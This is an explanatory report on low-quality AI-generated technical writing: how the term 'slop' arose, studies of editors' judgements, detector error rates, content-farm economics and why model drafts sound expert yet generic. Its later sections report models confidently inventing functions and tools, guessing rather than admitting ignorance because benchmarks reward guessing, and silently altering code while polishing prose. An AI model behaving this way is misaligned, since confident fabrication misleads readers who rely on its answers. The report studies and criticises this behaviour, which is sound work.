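# Low-quality AI-generated technical writing and how hard it is to tell from the genuine kind

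## What counts as low-quality AI-generated technical writing

Technical writing is text that people rely on to build, fix, operate or understand something: documentation, tutorials, answers on programming forums, bug reports and research papers. Language models can now produce all of these. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes by repeatedly adding a likely next word or part of a word. This procedure does not check a sentence against the device or code it describes. Developers can add such a check by letting the model run the code or open the manual, and a person who knows the subject can review the draft before publishing it. Problems start when someone publishes a draft without either check.

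Readers of technical text are badly placed to notice errors. Someone who opens a tutorial on database backups usually does not know how to back up a database. They can see whether the page is clear and well laid out, but not whether the command in the fourth step saves the data or overwrites it. A bad guide may look fine until somebody needs the backup.

### How "slop" got its meaning

Poor AI-generated content is usually called "slop". Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) traces the word from soft mud in the 1700s through food waste to rubbish in general. In the 2010s, according to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026), posters on anonymous forums such as 4chan used it for films and other culture they thought lazily made. The AI sense took hold in 2024. In *Word*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2024) found it in a Rolling Stone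 article from that January. On May 6, the X account @deepfates predicted that "slop" would enter the dictionary for unwanted AI content, as "spam" had for unwanted email.

Two days later, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) took up the comparison in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*. He used the word for content that is "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it", and wrote that not all AI-generated content is slop, just as not all promotional content is spam. His example was an AI-generated Microsoft travel guide that listed the Ottawa Food Bank among the sights. By June, The New York Times (2024) had quoted him on the word's usefulness.

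Dictionaries followed, but their definitions of "slop" differ in important ways. Oxford University Press shortlisted the word in *Oxford Word of the Year* (2024) after its use in the AI sense rose 332%. Its definition covers AI-generated content that people share "in an indiscriminate or intrusive way" and that others see as low-quality, inauthentic or inaccurate. Cambridge's June 2025 entry covers very poor internet content, "especially when it is created by artificial intelligence", so content made by people can also count. Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year that December and defined it as low-quality digital content that AI produces, usually in quantity.

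Willison has since settled on a fixed definition of slop as AI-generated content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed". This definition depends on what the sender did, so a reader often cannot apply it from the text alone. It also ignores accuracy, since an unreviewed answer can be right by luck, and it excludes a bad explanation that somebody asked a chatbot for. Willison does not apply it strictly himself. In April 2025 he called the AI-written comments that University of Zurich researchers had planted in a Reddit debate forum "grade A slop", while acknowledging that the researchers had reviewed them.

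Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Slop Matters* that slop has no sharp boundary, only a family resemblance among typical cases. Those cases look competent but have little substance, take far less effort to make than they would without AI, and are easy to mass-produce. Kommers and colleagues also defend slop, arguing that it meets demand for content too specialised for anyone to make by hand and that critics once sneered at Norman Rockwell too. That defence suits entertainment better than technical writing such as a wiring guide, which readers need to be correct.

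*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) distinguishes slop from spam, which serves a commercial or criminal interest, because well-meaning contributors can also send slop. It also distinguishes slop from invented functions, references or measurements, which are often called hallucinations. A text can contain no hallucinations and still waste its reader's time. Combining the dictionaries' focus on quality with Willison's focus on review, a workable definition of slop is low-quality AI-generated content that nobody adequately reviewed.

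### What professional editors mark as slop

In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) tried to define what makes text low-quality. They began with a written survey of 19 people, which they call interviews. Six respondents worked on natural language processing, five in writing, and the rest in machine learning, engineering, linguistics and philosophy. Eleven had already heard "slop" used about AI. Each respondent defined the word and listed the traits of sloppy text. Irrelevance came up most often, in nine responses, followed by factual error and repetition, with seven each.

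The researchers sorted the answers into categories, tested the categories with five professional copy-editors and settled on seven qualities in three groups. The last column of the table gives the agreement among the three editors who did the main round of work, measured by Gwet's AC1. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Group | Quality | What editors marked as a fault | Agreement (AC1) |
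|---|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | Many words, little information | 0.55 |
| Information utility | Relevance | Text that misses the question or purpose | 0.24 |
| Information quality | Factuality | False, invented or misleading claims | 0.75 |
| Information quality | Bias | One-sided claims, or no point of view where the text needs one | 0.73 |
| Style quality | Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns | 0.15 |
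| Style quality | Coherence | Poor organisation, ideas that do not connect | 0.51 |
| Style quality | Tone | Unnatural, wordy, needlessly complex or ill-suited language | 0.24 |

The three editors each had 15 to 30 years of experience. They read news articles averaging 871 words and answers of about 55 words that models had written to real Bing queries. Journalists wrote some of the articles, and Claude, GPT-4o or o1-pro wrote the others, in some cases after the researchers had told the model to avoid obvious AI habits. Each editor read 71 articles and 41 answers, including 45 articles and 10 answers that all three read. For every text, the editor first gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether it was slop, then highlighted the offending words and labelled the fault.

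The editors largely agreed on where the bad passages were. Depending on the pair of editors, between 64% and 80% of one editor's highlighted passages overlapped with the other's. But they hardly agreed on whether an article was slop. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 also means chance agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11, and AC1 from 0.07 to 0.21. On average an editor called 36% of the articles slop, but the editors did not pick the same articles. The higher figures in the table also need some caution. Shaib and colleagues prefer AC1 because the editors applied labels at very different rates, but kappa is no higher than 0.18 for any of the seven qualities.

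Texts with more highlighted passages were more likely to get a "yes" (a correlation of 0.63). In a regression on all the texts together, each of the seven faults raised the odds of a "yes", irrelevance most, followed by low density and poor tone. The faults that mattered varied with the kind of text. In news, they were low density, irrelevance, incoherence, bias and tone, while in short answers to questions, factual error and poor structure mattered most. They also varied with the editor. In news, four of the faults predicted one editor's verdicts, density alone predicted another's, and no single fault reliably predicted the third's.

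The short answers are closer to technical writing, which suggests that readers with a practical question care most about whether the answer is right. But the evidence is thin. None of the material was software documentation or a bug report, and copy-editors without engineering training could easily approve a fluent sentence about a function that does not exist.

Software did no better at reproducing the verdicts. Shaib and colleagues gave the editors' guide to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini, models now more than a year old, and asked for the same yes-or-no judgement. The models called between 3% and 8% of the texts slop, while the editors had called about a third of them slop. The models agreed with individual human verdicts roughly as often as would be expected by chance.

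### Authorship, correctness and usefulness

If experienced editors can point to the same bad sentences and still disagree on whether the whole text is slop, the word "slop" covers too much. It combines three questions: whether a machine wrote the text, whether the text is correct, and whether it is useful to the reader. Judging authorship requires evidence of where the text came from, such as an edit history or a named author with a track record. Judging correctness requires testing the claims, and judging usefulness requires knowing what the reader wanted. The guide that Shaib and colleagues gave their editors includes the example of a runner who asks how to improve a marathon time and receives a paragraph on the health benefits of running. The paragraph may be entirely true, but it doesn't help the runner get faster.

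AI-generated technical writing can be correct. Willison's website lists 78 small web tools, each with a description that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote. A description is correct if it matches what the tool does, regardless of who wrote it, and a visitor can check this by opening the tool.

AI-generated technical writing can also contain errors that stop readers from doing their work. Baltes and colleagues analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News, where programmers discuss their work, and found developers complaining of tutorials that lacked key information or relied on "a class that doesn't exist". The study collected discussions by searching for the phrase "AI slop", so it captures what annoyed people complain about but can't establish how common these faults are. Errors can also appear in diagrams. In 2010 the programmer Vincent Driessen drew a diagram of how to organise parallel versions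 of a project in Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Driessen (2026) describes finding a garbled copy on Microsoft's training site, apparently made by an image generator, with arrows missing or reversed and a label that read "continvoucly morged". A learner who had never seen the original would have had only the misspelling to warn them that the diagram was wrong.

People wrote worthless technical text long before AI did. Many app updates come with the note "Bug fixes and performance improvements," which is usually true, but users can't tell from it whether the crash they reported is gone. Several of the experts surveyed by Shaib and colleagues said that human prose can be slop too, and one gave excessive marketing copy as an example.

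Text that a person drafts and a model then polishes is harder to classify. In May 2026 the programmer Armin Ronacher, in a complaint that Willison reposted, described bug reports about an open-source coding tool called Pi. Each report contained a problem that a person had really observed, but the sender had put it through a model, which added guesses about the cause, misleading steps for reproducing the fault and proposed fixes to the wrong code, all in a confident tone. Ronacher wanted only the command the person ran, what they expected, what happened and the exact error. By contrast, *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) describes a researcher who works in a second language and has a model translate or rephrase a paper whose findings are entirely their own. If the translation is sound, the model has changed only the wording and added no claims.

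### Where "AI-written" begins

These cases make it useful to separate AI-written text, which a model mainly drafted, from AI-assisted text, which a person drafted and a model then edited or translated. Geng and Poibeau compared definitions of AI-generated text in the research literature and found no agreement. One definition counts any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended", which includes the translated paper. Another requires the text to be cohesive, grammatical and pertinent, which, read literally, would exclude a rambling answer that a chatbot wrote entirely.

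Most recent work no longer classifies text as simply human or AI-generated. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) uses four classes: human text, text that a model has lightly reworded sentence by sentence, text that a model has freely restructured, and text that a model has continued from a short opening. *MixDetect* (2026) scores each word and multiplies the scope of the editing by its intensity. Light editing across 80% of a page (0.8 × 0.1) therefore gets the same total as a heavy rewrite of 10% of it (0.1 × 0.8), so the total alone can't be used to distinguish a proofread manual from one with a single machine-made section. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026), people wrote with a model in an editor that logged the origin of every word or part of a word, and 74% of the resulting texts were mixtures. Researchers can apply any definition to these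 logs afterwards, but few published pages come with one.

*Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) argues that responsible writing depends much more on human oversight, verification and disclosure than on whether AI took part. That is surely right for a reader who has a server to repair. But a forum that bans machine-written answers still has to decide what counts as machine-written, and so does anyone who relies on a detector (software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text).

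The sensitivity of an AI-text detector is the share of AI-written texts that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags. The base rate is the share of all texts in a collection that are AI-written. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tutorials are AI-written, a base rate of 10%, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 90 AI-written tutorials and 45 human-written ones, so one flag in three is a mistake. If half the tutorials were AI-written, about one in twenty of the same detector's flags would be a mistake.

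All three figures depend on the definition of "AI-written". In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) ran human texts through GLTR, an early detector, which flagged 6.83% of them. After GPT-4o made edits that they class as extremely minor, GLTR flagged 40.87%. That is a very high false positive rate if a lightly edited text still counts as its author's own, but if every text modified by a machine counts as AI-written, the flags are correct and 40.87% is a rather low sensitivity.

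## Why technical text became cheap to produce but not to check

Before language models, a person had to write even the cheapest technical article. Businesses that critics called "content farms" had already cut most of the other costs. The best known was Demand Media, a Californian company that published how-to articles on eHow and other sites. In 2010 it was producing 5,700 articles and videos a day, according to Vator's *Demand Media files for IPO* (2010). Today's content farms follow much the same steps, but a model does most of the work that Demand Media paid people to do.

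### From search phrase to advertising revenue

Demand chose its topics with software that combined what people were searching for, which keywords advertisers were buying and what pages already existed, according to *Your Guide to Next Generation Content Farms* (Shaver, 2010). Daniel Roth of Wired magazine gave an example in WNYC Studios' *News Ex Machina*. Advertisers paid well to appear beside searches for "cake" and "butterfly", and few pages contained both words. A second program found longer searches that included them, and proofreaders earning eight cents a headline turned these into "How to Make Butterflies for Cake Decorating". Demand set the budget by multiplying the average price of an advertising click by the traffic it expected over five years, according to the technology writer Om Malik. Its chief executive said that topics chosen by algorithm earned 4.9 times as much as editors'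 ideas.

An operator with a language model can be much less selective. On longform.social, the operator of a site called Listicler describes having affiliate links, which pay a commission on sales, for around 70 software tools. A program made five list articles and three blog posts for each tool, 560 pages in all. The operator now calls this a mistake. The whole experiment cost about $40, using an existing Claude subscription for the text.

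Demand's freelancers researched their own topics, usually in a hurry. In CJR's *In Demand* (2010), Nicholas Spangler describes taking the work after a newspaper laid him off. Most topics paid between $3 and $15. His first article, on the medicinal uses of a conifer, took three hours and earned $15. He spoke to no doctors and relied largely on a study sponsored by a company that sold the remedy. In Time's *Working for the Web's Big Content Machine*, another reporter earned $15 for tips on recovering data from a hard disc and $7.50 for answering whether giraffes are sacred.

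An AI-driven content farm can simply copy other outlets. For 404 Media's *I Paid $365.63 to Replace 404 Media With AI* (2024), a reporter hired a freelancer to build a technology news site that plagiarised articles automatically. The site published 53 articles in one day. They were short, in perfect English and, as far as the reporter could tell, accurate.

Demand also paid for some editing. A copy editor got $2.50 an article, and software checked for plagiarism. Spangler's editor twice sent back his article on "How to Set Up a Pony Ride with No Ponies", first because it advised readers to rent ponies and then because he had no authoritative source on riding yaks. A content farm that uses a language model can replace the editor with a template. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes a network of more than 200 sites that DoubleVerify's ad-fraud researchers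 named "AutoBait". The operators had left their prompts visible in the sites' code, including instructions to put the most shocking points first, write "ultra-literal" headlines and make photos that looked as if a stranger had taken them on a phone. The articles often made no sense. They were slideshows for idle browsing, not technical guides, but the method doesn't depend on the subject.

Getting readers is harder than publishing. Demand reached them through its own large sites and the newspapers it supplied with articles. Newer operators often buy defunct websites for their reputation. In WNYC Studios' *Meet the Serbian DJ Running an AI Clickbait Business*, Nebojša Vujinović explains that a closed restaurant's old site may still have links from the BBC or Forbes, which help its new pages rank in search. He buys up to ten established sites a day. Many AutoBait sites also used lapsed domains,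 including one tied to a financial blogger who had died.

The money then comes from advertisements or affiliate links, as it did for Demand. That income can disappear quickly. In February 2011 Google changed its search rankings with an update called Panda, which Fortune's *Analysts like Demand Media its writers not so much* (2011) called Demand's "moment of reckoning". *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of online cybercrime communities, found operators of advertising-funded sites complaining of falling revenue since 2024, which they blamed on chatbots and the AI summaries above Google's search results. They responded by using models to publish more pages, each earning less. Some were wary of going too far, and one forum user never let AI write a full post because Google would flag it as "thin content".

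### How many visits repay an article

Model companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives rough conversions: a token is about 0.75 English words, and an average web page is about 2,500 tokens. Suppose an operator wants a 1,500-word tutorial based on three existing web pages. With 500 tokens of instructions, the model reads 8,000 tokens and writes 2,000. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Pricing* listed a cheap model, GPT-5.6 Luna, at $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. The cost is therefore:

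(8,000 × $0.20 + 2,000 × $1.20) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.004

That is 0.4 cents, down from 2 cents before a price cut in July, going by the old prices in *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model, would cost 18 cents. Either model would cost more if it wrote out long reasoning before answering. With Luna, a web search costs more than a draft, because OpenAI charges a cent per search. Two drafts and four searches come to just under five cents.

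People with technical experience charge far more. catalins.tech's *Publications That Pay You To Write Technical Articles* lists fees of $100 to $500. The cloud company DigitalOcean's *Ripple Writers Program* offers $500 an article and expects the writer to have built what the article describes. The articles promote DigitalOcean's own services, so, unlike an independent publisher, it doesn't need to earn the fee back from advertisements.

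The number of visits an article needs to break even is its cost divided by what a visit earns. Demand took in $11.81 per thousand page views in the first half of 2010, or a little over a cent each, so one cent is a reasonable estimate. The last column of the table uses a tenth of a cent, in case the complaints about falling revenue are right.

| Article | Cost | Visits needed at 1 cent each | Visits needed at 0.1 cents each |
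|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned technical article | $300 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| Demand Media article, around 2010 | about $17.70 | about 1,770 | about 17,700 |
| AutoBait page, 2026 | under $2.25 | under 225 | under 2,250 |
| Model draft with four web searches | $0.05 | 5 | 50 |

The five cents covers only the text. Images, hosting and domain names cost extra, and the AutoBait figure is probably closer to what a working farm spends per page. Even that figure is less than 1% of the $300 fee.

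These figures make obscure questions profitable to answer. Suppose ten people a month search for an error message from an old version of a database program. Over five years that is 600 visits, worth $6 at a cent each. A publisher would lose money paying a database administrator to write that page, and Demand would have lost money on it too. A page that cost five cents to produce would earn 120 times its cost. Technical subjects have many such questions because each version of a program can fail differently on each operating system.

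The operator doesn't need to guess which questions people will ask. If only one page in 20 finds readers, and that page gets 100 visits, the batch averages five visits a page and breaks even. Demand needed its algorithm because every bad guess cost it over $17. At that price, Listicler's 560 pages would have cost nearly $10,000. In 2010 the internet scholar Clay Shirky told Spangler that Demand would eventually run out of questions it could answer profitably, though he couldn't say whether that would take two years or fifty. Cheap drafting has since made it profitable to answer far more questions, including ones that almost nobody asks.

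Readers with rare problems are also the easiest to mislead. Someone who searches for a common error can compare dozens of pages, but someone with an unusual one may find only a single page that nobody tested.

### Who pays for checking

None of these sums covers checking whether the tutorial works. In DigitalOcean's *Write for DOnations*, an older programme that paid up to $400 for a tutorial, the author tested the finished draft by following it as a reader would. An editor with a technical background then followed every step again before looking at structure and style, and a second editor did a final review. A model can write the draft in a minute, but the editor still needs just as long to test it.

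*Workflow is All You Need* (2025) tests a system that writes news articles with models. It calculates the cost of an accepted article by dividing the cost of a draft by the share of drafts accepted. Drafts from plain GPT-5 cost 0.5 yuan each, but none were accepted. The paper's own system cost 0.7 yuan a draft and one in four was accepted, so each accepted article cost 2.8 yuan, or roughly 40 US cents. This excludes the time spent reading rejected drafts. If an editor who costs $40 an hour needs 15 minutes for each draft and accepts one in four, each accepted article costs $40 in editing and, at five cents a draft, 20 cents in writing.

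Editors used to save time by trusting experts. In *Generative AI has broken the subject matter expert/editor relationship*, Rachel Andrew (2026) writes that her team of writers at Google's Chrome browser could assume an engineer's draft was technically correct, even if it was badly written. They worked through each tutorial and asked questions to make the steps clearer. Over the past year, she writes, more drafts have arrived polished but wrong. Some come from experts who used a model to tidy the prose and didn't notice that it also changed the code. Others come from people whose employers asked them to cover subjects they don't know well, and who relied on a model for the research.

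Andrew's writers now have to check whether a programming interface has the methods a draft describes, whether a diagram makes sense and whether people said what the draft quotes them as saying. This takes more staff, with enough expertise to spot the errors. Andrew isn't against AI and uses it in her own publishing work. Her account covers one team and gives no error rate, but it shows how saving an expert a little work can create more work for somebody else. In *Content for Content's Sake*, Ronacher (2026) extends the complaint about AI-padded bug reports to messages of all kinds and argues that platforms should make it harder to submit text in bulk.

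The problem is worse for editors who buy articles from strangers. Jonathan Corbet edits LWN, a news site about Linux and free software funded mainly by subscriptions. He says that people trying to sell him machine-written articles now far outnumber genuine freelancers. One pitch blamed a fault in version 6.11 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, on a feature called sched_ext. The subject suited LWN's readers, but developers didn't add sched_ext until version 6.12. Corbet knew this, and an editor without his background might have commissioned the article. Another publication, Damn Interesting, has suspended its freelance programme because of low-effort submissions and proposals that it suspects came from models.

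Corbet has described how somebody put two of LWN's own conference reports through a model along with other text and published the result on the site WebProNews. Google News carried the copy, although it has long refused to carry LWN. Corbet (2026) complained in February about another WebProNews article, on Linux 7.0. He wrote that the site's publishers appear to take what people write, "inject a bunch of errors" and send it out. He didn't list the errors, so his account doesn't show how inaccurate the copies are. When he searched Google for "Linux 7.0", two of the seven top stories came from WebProNews. LWN's subscriptions were slightly down from the year before, but Corbet did not attribute this to AI alone and also mentioned the economy and world politics.

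Some errors reach readers because an editor missed them or no editor checked the text. In June 2025 Corbet pointed to an article in Linux Journal, once a leading magazine for Linux users, which announced that the Arch Linux distribution was adopting "rye-init", a program that does not exist. The magazine took the article down, but a reader soon found a French translation still near the top of a search engine's results. In *LLM-generated/-assisted articles on Fedora Magazine*, a discussion among Fedora users, one reader said that people seemed to be reporting computer problems after following Fedora Magazine's recent articles.

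A publisher pays for a draft once, but everyone who relies on the text has to check it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) makes this argument about research papers, and it applies equally to tutorials. If 200 readers each lose half an hour to the same wrong command, a page that cost five cents to produce has wasted 100 hours. The publisher loses none of that time and earns the same from each visitor whether the command works or breaks their server.

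*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the imbalance using two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on how scarce expertise is and how long errors take to show up, which can be years for a backup guide. The paper predicts that people will often release unverified work rather than wait for a check. The argument is theoretical, but it fits what Andrew and Corbet describe.

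### What AI has done to the cost of checking

AI tools have made some checks much cheaper, most clearly for code. OpenAI charges three cents per 20 minutes for a small isolated computer on which a model can run a tutorial's commands, and Anthropic charges five cents an hour after a free monthly allowance. A publisher could find out for a few cents whether a simple tutorial's commands run. However, a successful run does not show that the commands are safe on a real server with real data, or that the tutorial's explanation is correct.

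Factual claims cost more to check than to write. *VEX-Bench* (2026) had models write misinformation articles and then estimated what it cost an AI agent to fact-check each one. The cheapest models wrote an article for about 0.1 cents, and checking it cost over 20 cents. On average, web searches made up about two-thirds of the checking cost, and reading and reasoning made up the rest. The gap narrowed with more expensive writing models, but checking still cost several times as much as writing. The ratio could be quite different for technical tutorials, since these articles were misinformation.

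Twenty cents is still far less than an hour of an editor's time costs, and an agent that searched the kernel's release history would probably have caught the mistake about sched_ext. So checking has become cheaper, at least for claims that a search or a test run can settle. But the price of writing has fallen further, and a content farm that expects to earn a few cents from a page has no reason to spend 20 cents checking it. It is still expensive to do checks that need equipment, experience or time, such as finding out whether a database setting causes trouble after six months of heavy use.

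### Why developers draft with models

Many people who draft with a model have a reason to check the result, because their name is on it. Write That Blog's *Why developers use LLMs to write blog posts*, a 2026 survey, collected anonymous answers about writing technical posts from 181 people recruited through social media and a few developer chat servers. The sample is small and self-selected, and the answers about editing are self-reported, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

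People who always draft with a model were the least experienced writers. Of these, 40% had never written blog posts before and another 20% had written two a year at most. They tended to write for their job or to promote themselves, and their most common reason for using a model was a lack of time. People who often draft with a model wrote more for attention and were the most likely to say they wanted to publish more frequently. Occasional users included people who struggle with English or with writing in general. Among those who never draft with a model, 34% wrote because they enjoy it and 18% because it clarifies their thinking.

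Some of the writers make a good case for using a model. One tends to ramble while working out an idea, and has a model shorten and organize the result. Another struggles to write about projects while still in the middle of them, and uses a model to get "something rather than nothing" onto the page. A non-native English speaker said that writing coherently takes much less energy with a model. A developer who has just fixed an unusual fault can check a draft about it more easily than any editor, but might never have written it up without a model, so readers could gain a useful page.

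But the time saved may be smaller than it looks. Of those who generated drafts, 72% said they edited them substantially and 23% said they rewrote them completely. Only 13% thought the drafts sounded like them, and 11% thought the drafts captured their thinking. Even among people who gave the model their own rough draft, only 18% thought the new version captured their thinking well. One respondent found fixing a model's draft took longer than writing one from scratch. The survey counted both changes of tone and corrections of technical errors as substantial editing, so a heavily edited post may still contain commands that nobody ran.

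Only 27% disclosed using a model. Non-native English speakers disclosed it more often (33%) than native speakers (21%). The other posts give no indication of whether an expert wrote, rewrote or only skimmed them.

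## Why model-written text sounds expert and generic

A model-written draft can sound like an expert's work before any expert has read it and, for different reasons, like dozens of other pages on the same subject. Models pick up the expert tone from their training text and from the answers that developers reward. Their drafts sound alike because models tend to give typical answers and lack information about the system they are describing. Some of the same causes lead models to invent functions, version numbers and other details.

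### Where the expert tone comes from

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection that includes manuals, encyclopedias, research papers and forum posts. The result is a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to follow instructions and give answers that people find helpful.

A reference manual will state that a timeout is 30 seconds without adding "I think", because its author could look at the code. A model trained on many manuals can produce a sentence in the same confident tone about a timeout that nobody has looked up.

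*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) compared 2,000 ChatGPT answers with human answers to the same questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Software that counts words in psychological categories scored ChatGPT's answers 21% higher on analytical language and 13% higher on language that conveys confidence or influence. They had 10% fewer tentative words such as "perhaps" and 83% fewer fillers such as "you know", but no more words of certainty such as "always". Much of their confident tone seems to come from leaving out the doubts and asides that programmers include. The human answers also warned more often about a solution's side effects.

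Post-training probably strengthens this tone. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the language model to score well with that second model. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if the reward favours confidence and length over accuracy, training will push a model towards detailed fabrications. The paper doesn't measure the size of this effect, but the argument is plausible because raters, like readers of a tutorial, can judge clarity more easily than correctness. When Kabir and colleagues asked 12 programmers to choose between answers, four said they liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured language, and one of the 12 said, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something."

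Training on ratings can also make answers more accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which this training led models to repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can easily recognise those errors, but they are less likely to notice a wrong argument in a call to a rarely used function.

A model can also make human-written text sound expert. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, took 3,000 passages from research papers published in 2022 and had GPT-3.5 Turbo improve them, using prompts like those researchers use on their own drafts. The new versions had longer, more complex words and a less varied vocabulary. Twenty experts in the field read samples of both versions and, overall, rated the model's as more understandable and more exciting, though some of their comments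 about language models were negative. Readers therefore have good reason to like the style, but a model can apply it just as easily to a passage that contains a mistake.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues give a more precise explanation for why models so rarely admit that they lack an answer. Developers compare models on standard tests, and most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose that a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right. The expected scores are:

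Guess: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

"I don't know": 0

When a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. On 100 questions where its best guess has a 10% chance of being right, a model that always abstains gets no points, while a model that always guesses can expect 10 points and 90 wrong answers, with no penalty for the wrong ones.

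Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The other, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains some fabrication. A developer who wants to rank well therefore has a reason to train models to guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer and deducting points for mistakes. A correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the required confidence. If *t* is 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. An answer with a 90% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the model should give it.

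Changing the scoring method can reverse which of two models ranks higher. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article with the same title as the paper, gives results for two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns show those results with penalties applied.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score per 100, no penalty | Score, 1-point penalty | Score, 3-point penalty |
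|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |

The older o4-mini scored two points higher on accuracy but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The newer model shows that developers can get a model to abstain much more often with little loss of accuracy, though it was still wrong more often than it was right.

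### Why drafts resemble one another

When many answers to a request would be acceptable, a model often gives similar ones each time. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. Each model answered every request 50 times, at settings that allow a good deal of random variation. The researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

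Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

These figures exaggerate the effect. Any two answers to the same question share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so they will look similar even if they make different points. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs also exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real. Neither study collected human answers to the same requests, so we don't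 know how much more alike the models' answers are than people's would be. Jiang and colleagues now acknowledge that their comparison with unrelated answers is not a matched baseline.

Counting ideas avoids part of this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Metaphors for time were among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried, and some answers used less common images, such as a pickpocket or a glacier. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), researchers asked six models for words as unrelated to each other as possible. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most common words for all three model families. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 1.1 million poems from 16 models. The poems relied heavily on a small stock of words, openings and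 rhymes, but also included a long tail of unusual work.

Many researchers have blamed post-training for this sameness. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that it probably starts earlier. They trained a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 1,000 examples of instructions and answers. Thirty of these showed how to write a metaphor, but none dealt with the five subjects in the test or used the comparisons the researchers were looking for. The trained model still favoured a particular comparison for each of four of the five subjects.

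Fortier and colleagues then tried to change the favourites. Adding one example of a comparison that the model already preferred made it more dominant, and between 48% and 92% of the answers used it. After one example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river. It picked up an implausible example only after five to seven copies. The researchers conclude that post-training exposes and amplifies preferences from pretraining. How often a comparison appears in the training text didn't predict the favourites by itself, so models aren't simply repeating the most common ones.

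Metaphors and poems are very different from server manuals, although Fortier and colleagues saw similar convergence when they asked models to name a sorting algorithm. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence on factual writing in *What and Whose Knowledge?*. They asked 27 models about 155 subjects using 200 differently worded prompts, split the answers into 70 million separate claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. They measured diversity as the number of equally common claims that would give the same spread. It averaged 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model, and 3,110 for up to 40 pages from a Google search, which is 18.7% more. Newer models were generally more diverse than older ones, and giving a model search results increased its diversity. The subjects were general issues, public figures and historical events, so the gap may differ in size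 for software.

Sameness matters less in some technical writing than in a poem. If there is one correct command for restarting a service, every tutorial should give it. Sameness is a problem when several approaches would work but the reader sees only the usual one, which may not suit their system. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, found that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones. Writing with a model can also make people's own work less varied. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which essays that people wrote with a post-trained model varied less in meaning than essays written with a base model.

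Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, but a content farm that publishes hundreds of pages from one template has little reason to do this.

### What the writer has to supply

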